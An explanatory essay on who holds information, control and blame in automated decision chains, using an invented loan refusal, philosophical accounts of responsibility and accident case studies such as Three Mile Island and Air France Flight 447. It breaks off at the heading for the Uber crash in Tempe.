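# Who holds information and control in an automated decision chain, and who is blamed when it fails

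## What is a decision chain, and what can each person in it know, control and be blamed for?

A decision chain is the sequence of people, organisations and machines whose choices together produce one decision. Banks use these chains to grant or refuse credit, and employers use them to sort job applications. Typically one company builds an automated system, another may sell it, an organisation buys it and sets it up, and a person at the end, the frontline worker, operates it, approves its output or delivers its decision. Upstream means nearer to the design of the system, and downstream means nearer to the person the decision affects.

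Lawyers, philosophers, accident investigators and workplace researchers have written about these chains largely because they suspect that people earlier in the chain hold the information about a system and the control over it, while frontline workers are blamed when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a worker a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, and sometimes the last person to act deserves the blame.

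### An invented loan refusal

A developer builds a credit-scoring model, a program that turns facts about a person into a numerical estimate of how likely she is to repay. The developer finds in testing that the model scores people too low when they have less than two years of credit history in the country, and records this deep in a test report. A vendor licenses the model and sells it to banks, describing it in a short brochure as "validated". A bank buys it and decides to refuse loans to applicants who score below 600 unless head office agrees. At a branch, a loan officer enters applicants' details, signs the decisions and delivers them. One applicant, who moved to the country fourteen months ago after ten years of repaying loans elsewhere, scores 580. The officer signs the refusal and tells her, although she would have repaid every instalment.

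Real loan staff can have even less control than this invented officer. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler, in *Investigating the impact of substitutive decision-making AI systems*, studied a loan-consulting company whose employees could not influence, adapt or overrule the system's outcomes. According to a university press release on the science news service idw, the consultants still had to present each decision plausibly to the customer and justify it. The researchers interviewed 60 of them in 2019. At other banks, the Berlin research institute HIIG found several people acting at different stages of a lending decision, including front-desk staff and risk analysts, and they often stepped in rather than just watching the system's results. The invented officer has less control than these staff but more than the consultants, because he can send a file to head office but cannot lend on his own authority.

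### Information and control

Information here means what a person in the chain knows, or can find out in time, about how the system works and where it fails. The officer might get the developer's test report after three weeks of emails, but the applicant is sitting in front of him now, so he does not have that information for this decision. The bank could have demanded the report before it signed the contract, so it is partly responsible for not knowing what the report contains.

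The warning about short credit histories could get lost in several ways. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a paper on how law should treat chains of AI suppliers, notes that a user may be unaware of a risk because, among other reasons, suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality, or a supplier may not know that it has created the risk. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes a less culpable route, which he calls qualification attrition. An analyst writes a careful assessment, a system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. Nobody makes an obvious mistake, but the caveats have thinned out by the time they reach the executive. Hill's theory is plausible, but he offers no data for it.

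Buyers may also lack the means to check. In hiring, employers have no tools to assess how a vendor's model was trained, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026). Vendors claim neutrality, while employers rely on the vendors' assurances that the product complies with the law. In a German lending case decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the credit agency SCHUFA had scored an applicant, a bank had turned her down, and she wanted to know how the score was produced. SCHUFA argued that the bank was ultimately responsible for the decision, but the bank would not have had the information about the scoring logic, according to the law firm TLT. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court as saying that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all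 cases". That finding came from the German court that referred the case, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, so it may not hold for every lender.

People downstream hold some of the information. The officer has seen the applicant's foreign repayment records, which the model has no field for. After a year at the desk, he may also have noticed that newcomers with sound finances keep scoring badly. He therefore has evidence of where the system fails, but he doesn't know why it fails or whether the pattern extends beyond his branch.

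Control is the power to change the outcome, and a person can have it at three points. Control over design is the power to choose the data, decide what the model predicts and repair it. Control over deployment is the power to decide whether to use the system, which applicants it scores, where the threshold lies and who may depart from it. Control over the single case is the power to change what happens to one applicant. An officer's signature gives him no control if the software withholds the money whatever he writes. The officer in the example has a little control over the single case because he can refer the file, but only as far as the bank's rule about head office allows.

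| Party | Information about the system | Control over design | Control over deployment | Control over the single case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, test results, known weak spots | High | Some, through licence terms | None |
| Vendor | Part of the test results; customers' complaints | Some, if it adapts the model | High over who buys it and with what guidance | None |
| Bank | Its own refusal and default rates; little about the model's workings | Little | High: purchase, threshold, override rules | High, through head office |
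| Loan officer | The score, and patterns he notices at his desk | None | None | Little: he can refer a file |
| Applicant | Almost none | None | None | Little: she can correct her data or complain |

The table shows the information and control each party typically has. But a bank that builds its own model occupies the first three rows, and a small lender may not have a real head office.

### Four things "responsible" can mean

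Each party can say, with some justice, that someone else is responsible for the refusal. The developer only built the model, and the vendor only sold it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) attributes this to building systems from separate parts, where each company answers for the components under its direct control and may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain. Some of the confusion also comes from the word "responsible", which can mean at least four different things.

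Causal responsibility is how much a person's action contributed to an outcome, whether or not the person deserves blame. The officer's signature was the last step before the refusal, but it made little difference because a colleague would have signed the same form. He may have contributed more by not referring the file. The bank's threshold made a great difference, because the applicant would have got her loan if it had been set at 570 points.

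A person is blameworthy for an outcome if they deserve moral criticism for it. On most accounts, this depends on what the person knew and could control, so the table above is relevant to judging who is blameworthy.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a paper about the government of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a manager, a court, a parliament or a journalist, and the consequences can be as informal as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include possible sanctions. Bovens includes them because without them the actor merely volunteers information, but he uses the broader term "consequences"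 so that rewards count too. Transparency is therefore not enough for accountability, and a bank that publishes its refusal rates is not accountable for them unless a particular person or body can question it about them.

Liability is being legally required to pay or be punished for a harm.

The loan officer can be accountable, blameworthy or liable without being the other two. If the applicant complains, the officer may have to explain the refusal to his manager, answer questions and lose some of his bonus. He is then accountable, even if he followed every rule and could not have known that the score was wrong. He is blameworthy if he saw the foreign repayment records, knew that head office usually approves such files, and still signed the refusal because it was nearly the end of his working day. But if nobody ever asks about it, he is neither accountable nor liable. In a country that licensed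 loan officers and fined them for unjustified refusals, he could be liable without blame for a refusal that nobody in his position could have recognised as a mistake.

Organisations can assign accountability and liability by rule, but causal responsibility and blameworthiness depend on what people actually did and knew. An organisation can therefore put a person in the chain just to have someone to answer for its decisions. *Crediting Humans* (2025), a study of consumer lending, notes that lenders and regulators place humans in automated processes to correct the system, to help customers deal with it, and to assign accountability and liability.

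Accountability also depends on whom the applicant can question. She can question the officer across the desk but not the developer. The officer mostly has to justify the bank's and the developer's conduct to her, and only a little of his own. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on organisations that use decision software, draws on a broader notion of accountability in which many actors, at each stage of a system's life, owe an explanation of their own part. In the lending chain, the developer would have to answer to somebody for the test report.

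### How safety research arrived at the problem

Engineers and psychologists have long studied the frontline worker's predicament in chemical plants, cockpits and power stations. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who try to remove the human operator as unreliable still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator has to monitor the machine and take over when something abnormal happens. Unused skills decay, so the operator is out of practice just when the job requires better than average skill. Even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. And if the company installed the machine because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no clear standard for judging its output, so "the human monitor has been given an impossible task,"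 Bainbridge wrote.

Her paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and it concerns industrial processes that change by the second. A loan officer does not control such a process, but the question about standards applies to him unchanged. So does the practice of leaving people whatever the designer could not automate, which in a bank includes telling applicants in person that they have been refused. Ergonomists still take her paper as a starting point. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies her idea that a solution can enlarge its own problem to training, procedures and design.

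Later psychologists named one part of the monitoring problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) links it both to missing problems that the machine does not flag and to acting on its wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, uses a measure from an earlier review that counts how often people abandon a correct initial judgement for the machine's wrong one. The strength of the bias in ordinary work is uncertain, since the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not, with much weaker evidence among experts doing tasks from their own jobs.

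Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguished active failures, which are errors by front-line operators that do harm at once, from latent failures, which are decisions by designers and managers that may have no effect for years until a local event triggers them. He supported the distinction with an analysis of 180 reports of significant events in the nuclear power industry, which found 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8% of these.

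Reason's figure for the operators' share seems to count only failures to follow procedures. These made up 16% of the human performance problems, which were 52% of all causes, so they come to about 8% of the total. A further 18% of the human performance problems came from lack of knowledge or training, which he evidently attributed to the organisation. Adding them would roughly double the operators' share but still leave it under a fifth. *Operating at the Sharp End* (Cook and Woods, 1994) reports surveys that attributed between 70% and 82% of anaesthetic incidents to the human element. Hospitals differ from nuclear plants, but some of the gap probably comes from where investigators stopped looking for causes. Woods and Cook observe in *Perspectives on Human Error* that the search tends to end at the nearest person who could have acted differently.

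Cook and Woods also supplied the vocabulary that safety researchers still use. They credit Reason with the phrase "sharp end" for the people who deal directly with the hazard, such as pilots, nurses and anaesthetists. They add a "blunt end", where managers, system architects, designers and technology suppliers set the constraints and resources for work at the sharp end. In the lending chain, the loan officer is at the sharp end, and the developer, the vendor and the bank's management are at the blunt end. Writing later for medical readers in *Human error*, Reason (2000) called the habit of tracing accidents to inattentive or forgetful individuals at the sharp end the "person approach", and contrasted it with a "system approach".

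In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) use the term "responsibility-authority double bind" for cases where practitioners at the sharp end have responsibility for an outcome but lack the authority to take the actions they see as necessary. (Their "responsibility" means what this report calls accountability, sometimes with liability added.) One of their examples comes from a nuclear plant. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the American regulator encouraged utilities to write detailed procedures, and this plant's managers required workers to follow them to the letter. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted one another. Workers were in the wrong if they departed from a bad procedure, and also if they followed it and did a bad job. Waiting for formal permission to deviate reduced output. As licensed professionals, the workers could also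 be fined personally. They coped through what the researcher who studied the plant called a "covert work system", which one worker described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

Woods and colleagues describe the research on separating authority from responsibility as limited but consistent in finding that it makes an organisation worse at handling surprises. They also apply the idea to an expert system that takes over a diagnosis and presents its answer as advice. In hindsight, the person working with the system is wrong if they reject good advice, follow bad advice, or rightly distrust the advice but then handle the problem badly themselves.

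The loan officer is more exposed to blame for a bad loan than for a wrong refusal. If he persuades head office to lend to someone who scored 580 and she defaults, the bank has a record of the loss with his name on the file. If he signs the refusal of someone who would have repaid, there are no missed payments to record, and nobody learns of the mistake unless she complains.

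## Why should blame depend on what a person knew and could control?

The loan officer who signed the refusal did not know that the score was wrong, and he could have done little about it if he had. Aristotle gave the classic account of both excuses in *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BC. He observed that people praise and blame voluntary actions and pardon involuntary ones, which happen under compulsion or through ignorance.

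### Control and knowledge

Aristotle counted an action as compelled only if its cause lies outside the person and the person contributes nothing, as when the wind carries someone off. A sensible captain will throw cargo overboard in a storm, though nobody would in calm weather. Because the captain chooses to do it, Aristotle called the act mixed and closer to voluntary. He allowed that people sometimes pardon a wrong done under pressure that nobody could withstand. An officer who signs because he fears for his bonus is like the captain. If the software withholds the money whatever he writes, he is closer to the man carried off by the wind.

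Ignorance of particular circumstances can excuse a person, such as mistaking a heavy stone for pumice or not knowing that a drink meant to save someone will kill him, but ignorance of right and wrong does not. Aristotle also thought that the person must regret the act on learning the truth, although regret seems to affect what people think of the officer afterwards more than whether he deserved blame for signing. Ignorance is also no excuse for someone who brought it on himself. Aristotle noted that lawmakers doubled the penalties for drunken offenders because the offenders could have avoided getting drunk.

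Modern philosophers call these the control condition and the knowledge (or epistemic) condition. The usual view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), is that a person is morally responsible for an action if and only if she meets both. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish the two in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Montminy adapts one of their examples, in which a driver called Kit reverses over a kitten he has not seen. Kit freely holds the wheel and presses the pedal, and he is responsible for doing so, but not for running over the kitten. One could also say that Kit does not *freely* run over the kitten, which would make knowledge a part of control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* records that philosophers disagree about this.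 The verdict on the loan officer is much the same either way, but the example shows that somebody who cannot tell what his action will do has less control over the outcome than he appears to have.

Fischer and Ravizza are better known for their account of control. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer explains that it is based on a distinction between regulative control and guidance control. People have regulative control when they could have done something else. They have guidance control when they act from their own way of making decisions and that way of deciding responds to reasons. An officer who reads the file, thinks the refusal correct and signs it has guidance control over signing, even if the software would have sent the refusal without him. Fischer and Ravizza hold that guidance control is the kind responsibility needs. Todd and Tognazzini (2008) doubt that it is enough.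 In *A Problem for Guidance Control*, they describe a case in which someone has guidance control and still does not seem responsible.

The knowledge condition may also cover several kinds of awareness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four things a person may need to be aware of: what she is doing, what makes it wrong, what may follow from it, and what else she could do. The officer knows that he is signing a refusal. Whether he foresees the harm depends partly on how specific his foresight has to be. On a strict view, he must believe that his signature might turn away a creditworthy customer, while on a looser view he need only believe that it might wrong somebody in some way. He may also be unaware of an alternative, for example if nobody told him that head office reviews files on request.

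### The argument, and four loan officers

The case for protecting the frontline worker can now be put in three premises and a conclusion.

1. People deserve blame for a harm only so far as they controlled it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing.
2. The frontline worker usually has less control and less knowledge than the people upstream.
3. It is unjust to put the most blame on somebody who does not deserve the most.

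So it is usually unjust to blame the frontline worker most.

The conclusion does not quite follow. Knowledge and control limit how much blame a person can deserve, but someone with a lot of both can still deserve little by behaving well. Suppose the developer had printed the warning on page one and phoned the bank, and the officer had ignored the resulting memo out of laziness. The developer would have had more knowledge and control, but the officer would deserve more blame. The argument therefore needs another premise, that the people upstream used their knowledge and control no better than the worker used his. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates attributing an outcome to a person from blaming her for it. An outcome is attributable to a person if she caused it, could have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. She deserves blame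 for it only if she also fell short of a duty, or of the care that people owe one another. The extra premise is easy to accept in the invented loan refusal, because the developer buried the warning, the vendor left it out of the brochure and the bank never asked, but in a real case someone has to establish it.

The premise that the worker has less control and knowledge is an empirical claim, and it is false of some workers. To see how much depends on it, suppose that the officer either knows or does not know that the model underrates newcomers, and that he either has or lacks a usable veto, meaning that he can stop a refusal in the time he has and without ruinous consequences for himself.

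The officer who knows of the fault and has a usable veto cannot excuse himself with this argument, because he could have got the applicant her loan by filling in a form. He may well deserve more blame for this refusal than anyone else in the chain, and a bank that disciplines him is not scapegoating him. But one person's blame does not reduce another's, so his guilt does not excuse the developer or the vendor.

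The officer who has a veto but does not know of the fault is the person management is most likely to describe as having had the final say. He did have it, in the sense that the outcome would have changed if he had not signed. But he could not tell which loan refusals to veto, and vetoing them at random would have meant making bad loans along with good ones. He is blameless unless his ignorance is his own fault, and the veto the bank gave him was of little use without the test report.

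An officer who knows of the fault but has no veto is in what the safety researchers called a double bind. He is not to blame for the refusal if the software would have issued it regardless. He can be to blame for what was still in his power, such as failing to tell his manager or letting the applicant believe that the score was sound. Saying that a colleague would have signed the same form should not be enough to excuse him. The political theorist Dennis Thompson points out in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that if this excuse works for one official, it works for all the others, and then nobody is responsible. He would count an action as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient action been present. The officer's signature is a cause of the refusal by this test, but whether he deserves blame for it still depends on how much control he had.

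Philosophers disagree most about the officer who has no veto. Suppose he dislikes newcomers and signs with pleasure. He acts on his own reasons, so on Fischer's account he can be responsible for signing even though he could not have changed the result. Neil Levy thinks a person can deserve blame only if he believed he had alternatives. Carolina Sartorio thinks a person who believed he had none can still deserve blame, as long as that belief played no part in his deliberation. Fischer and Sartorio seem right about the officer who signs with pleasure. But most officers without a veto sign because they believe they have no alternative, and that belief can excuse them even on Sartorio's view.

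The officer with neither the knowledge nor the veto meets neither condition for blame, so even slight blame for the refusal would be unjust. That officer can still deserve blame for being rude to the applicant. The consultants in the German study came close to the officer's position, at least in terms of control, since they could not overrule the system.

Real officers fall between these versions. The officer in the original story can refer a file but cannot lend, and he suspects a fault that he cannot prove. Alexander Guerrero argues that a person who is unsure whether an action is permissible can be blameworthy for going ahead, even if he is not to blame for being unsure. On that view, the officer's suspicion gives him a duty to refer the file, though a modest one, because referring is all he can do.

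### Replies

The most obvious reply is that the officer could have asked, and that ignorance does not excuse him if he is to blame for it. Devitt (2022), writing about soldiers who work with AI targeting systems, states that uninformed people are not blameworthy unless they prevented themselves from being informed, and this rule fits the officer too.

Holly Smith used the term "benighting act" for an earlier act or omission that leaves a person ignorant, such as throwing away the manual. Several philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, argue that a person is to blame for acting in ignorance only if she is to blame for the benighting act. If blame requires awareness, she is to blame for that act only if she knew at the time that it was wrong, or was to blame for not knowing. The same test then applies to whatever caused that earlier ignorance, so she is to blame only if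 the chain leads back to something she did knowing it was wrong. Since people seldom throw away manuals knowing it is wrong, these philosophers conclude that most blame for ignorant wrongdoing is unwarranted.

Most philosophers think this reasoning is mistaken, although they disagree about where. William FitzPatrick denies that the act that left a person ignorant has to be knowingly wrong. He argues that ignorance is culpable when a person could reasonably have been expected to find out what he didn't know, given his abilities and the opportunities his social setting offered, and failed to do so because of a vice such as laziness, arrogance or incuriosity. Levy objects that people cannot reasonably be expected to correct a vice that they do not recognise as one.

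Anyone who wants to protect frontline workers has a reason to side with FitzPatrick. The strict view excuses the officer, but it also excuses a bank manager who bought the model without ever thinking to ask for test results. FitzPatrick's view can hold both responsible, though they had very different opportunities to learn, since only the manager could have had the results in time. The officer's ignorance is innocent on his first day, but it is partly his own fault if he has watched sound newcomers fail for a year without once sending an email about it. Levy's objection has some force when the culprit is one person with a settled outlook, but much less when an organisation employs people to question suppliers.

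Thompson rejects ignorance as an excuse both when it is deliberate, as when officials preserve their deniability, and when it is negligent. Executives can be blamed for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, for example because they had rewarded speed. So a bank that pays its officers by the number of files they close cannot excuse itself by saying it did not expect them to stop looking closely at the files.

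A second reply is that the officer took a job that includes signing decisions, and people who accept such a job accept responsibility for what they sign, as a ship's captain does for the ship. The comparison comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who used a drunken captain to separate several senses of responsibility. One of these, role responsibility, consists of the duties that come with a position, such as a captain's duty to anticipate storms or a loan officer's duty to read the file.

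The officer's role gives him duties, and he can be blamed for neglecting them, but it does not replace control and knowledge. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) build on Hart and hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had a role that covered it, her action was a key part of the explanation for it, and she had the capacity to be responsible, which includes access to the relevant information. Hart's captain meets all three requirements, since he knew that he was drinking and could have stopped. The officer who cannot get the test report does not meet the third, because he lacks access to relevant information.

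An employer can also assign a role that nobody could perform. Porter and colleagues propose that a role's duties should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and compatible with the person's other duties. They give the example of expecting a driver to take over an automated car instantly. If the officer sees only the score, he can't make sure that every refusal is correct. That duty also conflicts with his duty to refuse everybody below 600 unless head office agrees. These problems remain even though he accepted the job, because he probably didn't know then what the model gets wrong.

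People upstream have roles too, and the duties of those roles can outweigh a smaller causal contribution. Thompson gives the example of an oil company executive whose failures contributed less to a spill than the rig workers' failures did. If the executive's failures were a dereliction of duty, it can still be right to name them among the most important causes.

The last reply drops the idea of desert. On forward-looking views, blame is justified by its effects. If blaming loan officers makes them check their files more carefully, that is a reason to blame them, whatever they knew. Aristotle noticed a limit to this. He wrote that nobody gains by being urged not to feel hot or hungry, since they will feel it anyway. Thompson likewise argues that incentives are less likely to work on people who could not reasonably believe themselves responsible. So someone who cares only about effects will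 often end up blaming the people with control.

A forward-looking theorist, who justifies blame by its effects, will not always excuse ignorance, because the prospect of blame can lead people to learn what they don't know. An officer who expects trouble over wrong refusals may refer more files and keep asking the vendor for the report, and applicants may be better off for it. Blaming him before he knew anything would then do some good but still be unfair to him. If the theorist judges blame only by its effects, she must accept that unfairness as a drawback or deny that it is one. She must also count the effect on everyone else, since a bank that can settle every complaint by disciplining an officer has less reason to examine its threshold. Which effect is larger is a factual question, and the answer may differ from bank to bank.

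### Many hands, responsibility gaps and misplaced blame

Even if the argument is sound and the officer does not deserve the blame, someone else might. The loan refusal could go wrong in three ways, which people often confuse.

| Failure | Who deserves blame? | A version of the loan refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Problem of many hands | Several people, each for a small part | The warning is hard to find, the brochure a little short, the threshold a little high and the officer a little hurried |
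| Responsibility gap | Nobody | The model keeps learning after delivery and starts to underrate newcomers in a way that no reasonable test would have caught |
| Misplaced blame | Somebody upstream, but people blame somebody else | The developer hides a fault that it knows about, and the bank dismisses the officer |

Thompson (1980) named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. In government, so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. He rejected two common solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everybody together, and argued for judging each person by what he or she caused and willed. In his later paper, he admits that even after investigators have given every individual a fair share of the blame, the harm from an oil spill or a financial crisis can exceed the sum of those shares.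 It helps to describe the outcome more precisely. Perhaps no individual caused "the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill", but particular people did fail to take the usual precautions in drilling the well.

Investigators can also use the number of people involved as an excuse for blaming no one. The commission that examined the attacks of 11 September 2001 declined to assign individual blame, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Thompson understands the political calculation but thinks it had serious drawbacks, including a report that gives future decision makers inadequate guidance.

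Matthias (2004) makes a more radical argument in *The responsibility gap*, starting from a customary rule about machines. The operator is responsible for a machine that behaves as its maker specified, because the manual lets her predict and direct it. The maker is responsible if the machine has a flaw. This rule does not fit learning machines, because they change after they leave the factory. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting on which a lot of money depends. The operator did not direct the lift to do this, and the maker could not have predicted it, so nobody had enough control to be responsible. Matthias adds that trial-and-error learning makes some errors unavoidable, so better engineering would not remove them all. He thinks society must either give up such machines,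 which he considers unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

It is sometimes acceptable that nobody is to blame for a harm. Matthias himself describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. A wrongly refused applicant has a stronger complaint than the vehicle's owners, because she did not agree to the risk. But the bank could reconsider her application or compensate her without first finding somebody to blame.

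Other philosophers doubt that there are such gaps. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, consider outcomes that several people bring about together, and argue that claims of a shortfall in individual responsibility are "too quick" and result mainly from a mistake of method. Because they discuss joint action rather than learning machines, their argument applies most directly to the problem of many hands. On AI, Porter and colleagues say that responsibility must trace back to people and institutions unless it can "simply evaporate". This rejects Matthias's conclusion that sometimes nobody meets the conditions, but offers little argument against it.

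Rubel and colleagues have a better answer, though they leave open whether any real gaps exist. They observe that Matthias looks only at what the machine did at the moment of harm. In one of his examples, a robot pet teaches itself to gallop and knocks over a child. The maker may not have been able to predict the gallop, but it decided to sell a heavy, mobile and unpredictable toy to families, perhaps without testing whether it could knock over a toddler. It controlled that decision and could have known the risk. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that a maker might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warning of the dangers. He calls this a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. A gap therefore seems possible, but only if the people who built, sold and deployed the machine also took reasonable care over those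 decisions, so gaps will be rarer than the word "learning" suggests.

The refusal in the invented example is not a responsibility gap, because the developer knew about the fault before the model was sold. If the bank or the public blames the officer, the blame is misplaced. Elish's moral crumple zone is a case of this kind. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of research on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system unless organisations assign roles explicitly. Blame can be misplaced without anyone acting in bad faith, since a customer who has met only the officer will naturally be angry with the officer.

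Sometimes, though, somebody arranges it. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, by analogy with money laundering. In their simplest example, which involves no computer, a university department chair wants to abolish a subject, hands the decision to a committee whose members he knows will abolish it, and tells the protesters that the committee made the decision. Rubel and colleagues define laundering by five conditions, which a bank could meet as follows.

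1. The bank is morally responsible for its lending.
2. It ensures that something else, here the officer's signature, plays some causal part in each refusal.
3. It implies that the signature has a quality that matters morally, for example that it is an independent check.
4. It thereby obscures how far its own threshold settled the result.
5. As a result, it fails to give an adequate account of refusals for which it is responsible.

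Rubel and colleagues think this is wrong mainly because it stops people from demanding the bank's reasons, and it can be wrong even where the refusals themselves are justified. Likewise, the committee might have been right to abolish the subject. A chair who set up the same committee because he believed in democratic government would not be laundering anything, even if he could foresee the vote, because he would only have to account for letting the committee decide. Laundering more often uses a machine than a person. Uber's co-founder said of the company's higher fares at busy times that "the market is setting the price", although Uber had designed the system that set them. But Rubel and colleagues say that a human in the loop can serve just as well. They also note that a company can launder by using talk of a responsibility gap to avoid explaining why it sold the product.

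Agency laundering is usually deliberate, as with the department chair, but the definition does not strictly require intent. The paper that introduces the definition leaves open how much inadvertent laundering matters. The bank in the example may have added the signature years ago for a good reason and only later found it convenient.

Rubel and colleagues' example of a body that avoided laundering is less reassuring than they suggest. In the *Loomis* case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but required them to support its use with independent factors. They approve of this rule because it places responsibility squarely on the trial court. They admit that a judge might be giving reasons for a conclusion the score had already suggested, in which case his reasons would obscure the score's influence. A judge, though,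 has the authority to depart from the score. If a bank copied the rule and told its officers to write their own reasons for refusing each applicant who scored below 600, but still forbade them to lend to those applicants, the files would show a human judgement in every case even though the threshold had determined nearly all of them.

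## How did the nearest operator come to take the blame in well-known accidents?

Hardly anyone investigates a loan refusal, but a plane crash or a reactor accident leaves official reports, months of press coverage and sometimes a trial, so researchers can compare what the operators knew and controlled with the blame they received. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) did this for the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, to study who takes responsibility for an action when people and machines share control of it. She drew on official reports, histories and journalists' reconstructions for the events, and mostly on American news coverage for the blame. She then applied the idea of a moral crumple zone to self-driving cars, including an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

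Elish argues that responsibility falls on the operator nearest the accident, even though that person had limited control. She calls the operator a "moral crumple zone" because, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects "the integrity of the technological system." People then go on thinking that the machine is sound and the human is its faulty part. This can happen without anyone planning it, through how engineers divide up the work and how journalists tell the story. Elish examines public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, though she expects those perceptions to influence the law.

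### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and backup pumps started within seconds. But somebody had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, so the backup water could not get through. Cooling water was also draining out through a relief valve that had opened to release pressure and jammed open.

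The operators in the control room faced many alarms at once. According to Elish, no instrument directly showed the level of the cooling water. The operators had to infer it from a separate tank, which stayed full while the reactor was losing water. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. More than sixteen hours passed before the reactor had adequate cooling again, and over a third of the core melted. These operators had working controls and far more time than the people in the other two accidents, but the time was of little use while the readings were misleading.

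Managers and designers had made the accident more likely. The managers had ignored a record of trouble with the plant's filters, and they chose not to shut the reactor down even though the clogged pipe had been causing problems for weeks. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. The designers had expected the automation to run the plant with limited human oversight, and the control room gave operators a poor picture of the plant's physical state.

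A presidential commission led by John Kemeny investigated the Three Mile Island accident. It described the underlying problems as systemic, and one of its central recommendations was to pay more attention to how people use control rooms. Yet early in its report the commission also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Press coverage had already emphasized human error. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". In May an Associated Press story reported that the operators had unintentionally made the accident far worse than it need have been because they could not work out what the reactor was doing. That reason largely excuses them, but the article mentioned only at the end that control rooms were often badly designed.

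Twenty years later, the journalist Mike Gray still said in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened. He may be right, but the operators probably would not have intervened if a gauge had shown them the water level. The blame Elish describes in this case appeared in the press and in popular accounts, and she mentions no prosecution of the operators.

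### Air France Flight 447

The Airbus A330 is a fly-by-wire aircraft, meaning the pilots' controls send signals to a computer, which moves the plane's control surfaces. Normally the computer blocks any command that would make the plane stall, or lose lift because its wings meet the air at too steep an angle. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Flight 447, an A330 flying from Brazil to France. The autopilot needs those readings, so it disconnected, and the computer passed control to the pilots without the stall protection. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled the nose up. A few seconds later a synthetic voice announced "STALL".

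Every pilot learns to recover from a stall by pointing the nose down. Elish accepts that the crew should have had the knowledge and the time to do this. One minute and seventeen seconds after the change of mode, the plane was still above 30,000 feet and they could still have recovered it. But neither pilot could feel through the control sticks what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back without either knowing. The wings' angle to the air eventually reached 41 degrees, so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

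Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up on the A330 and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. The two junior pilots had done most of their flying in Airbus planes, where pilots spend more time monitoring than flying, so they had little practice for a situation like this one. Bainbridge had described this problem in a 1983 paper. In 1986, an expert quoted in a newspaper article about Airbus's first fly-by-wire jet promised that the computers would protect the plane from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

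France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded that the frozen sensors had started the chain of events and that the crew's responses had led to the crash. It also listed the pilots' training and the feedback the aircraft gave them among the causes. American headlines focused on the pilots. CNN's report opened with the crew's "total loss of cognitive control" and covered the sensors, which Airbus had been replacing, only in its second half. The pilots had died with their passengers and could not be prosecuted, but French courts later tried Air France and Airbus.

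### The Uber crash in Tempe

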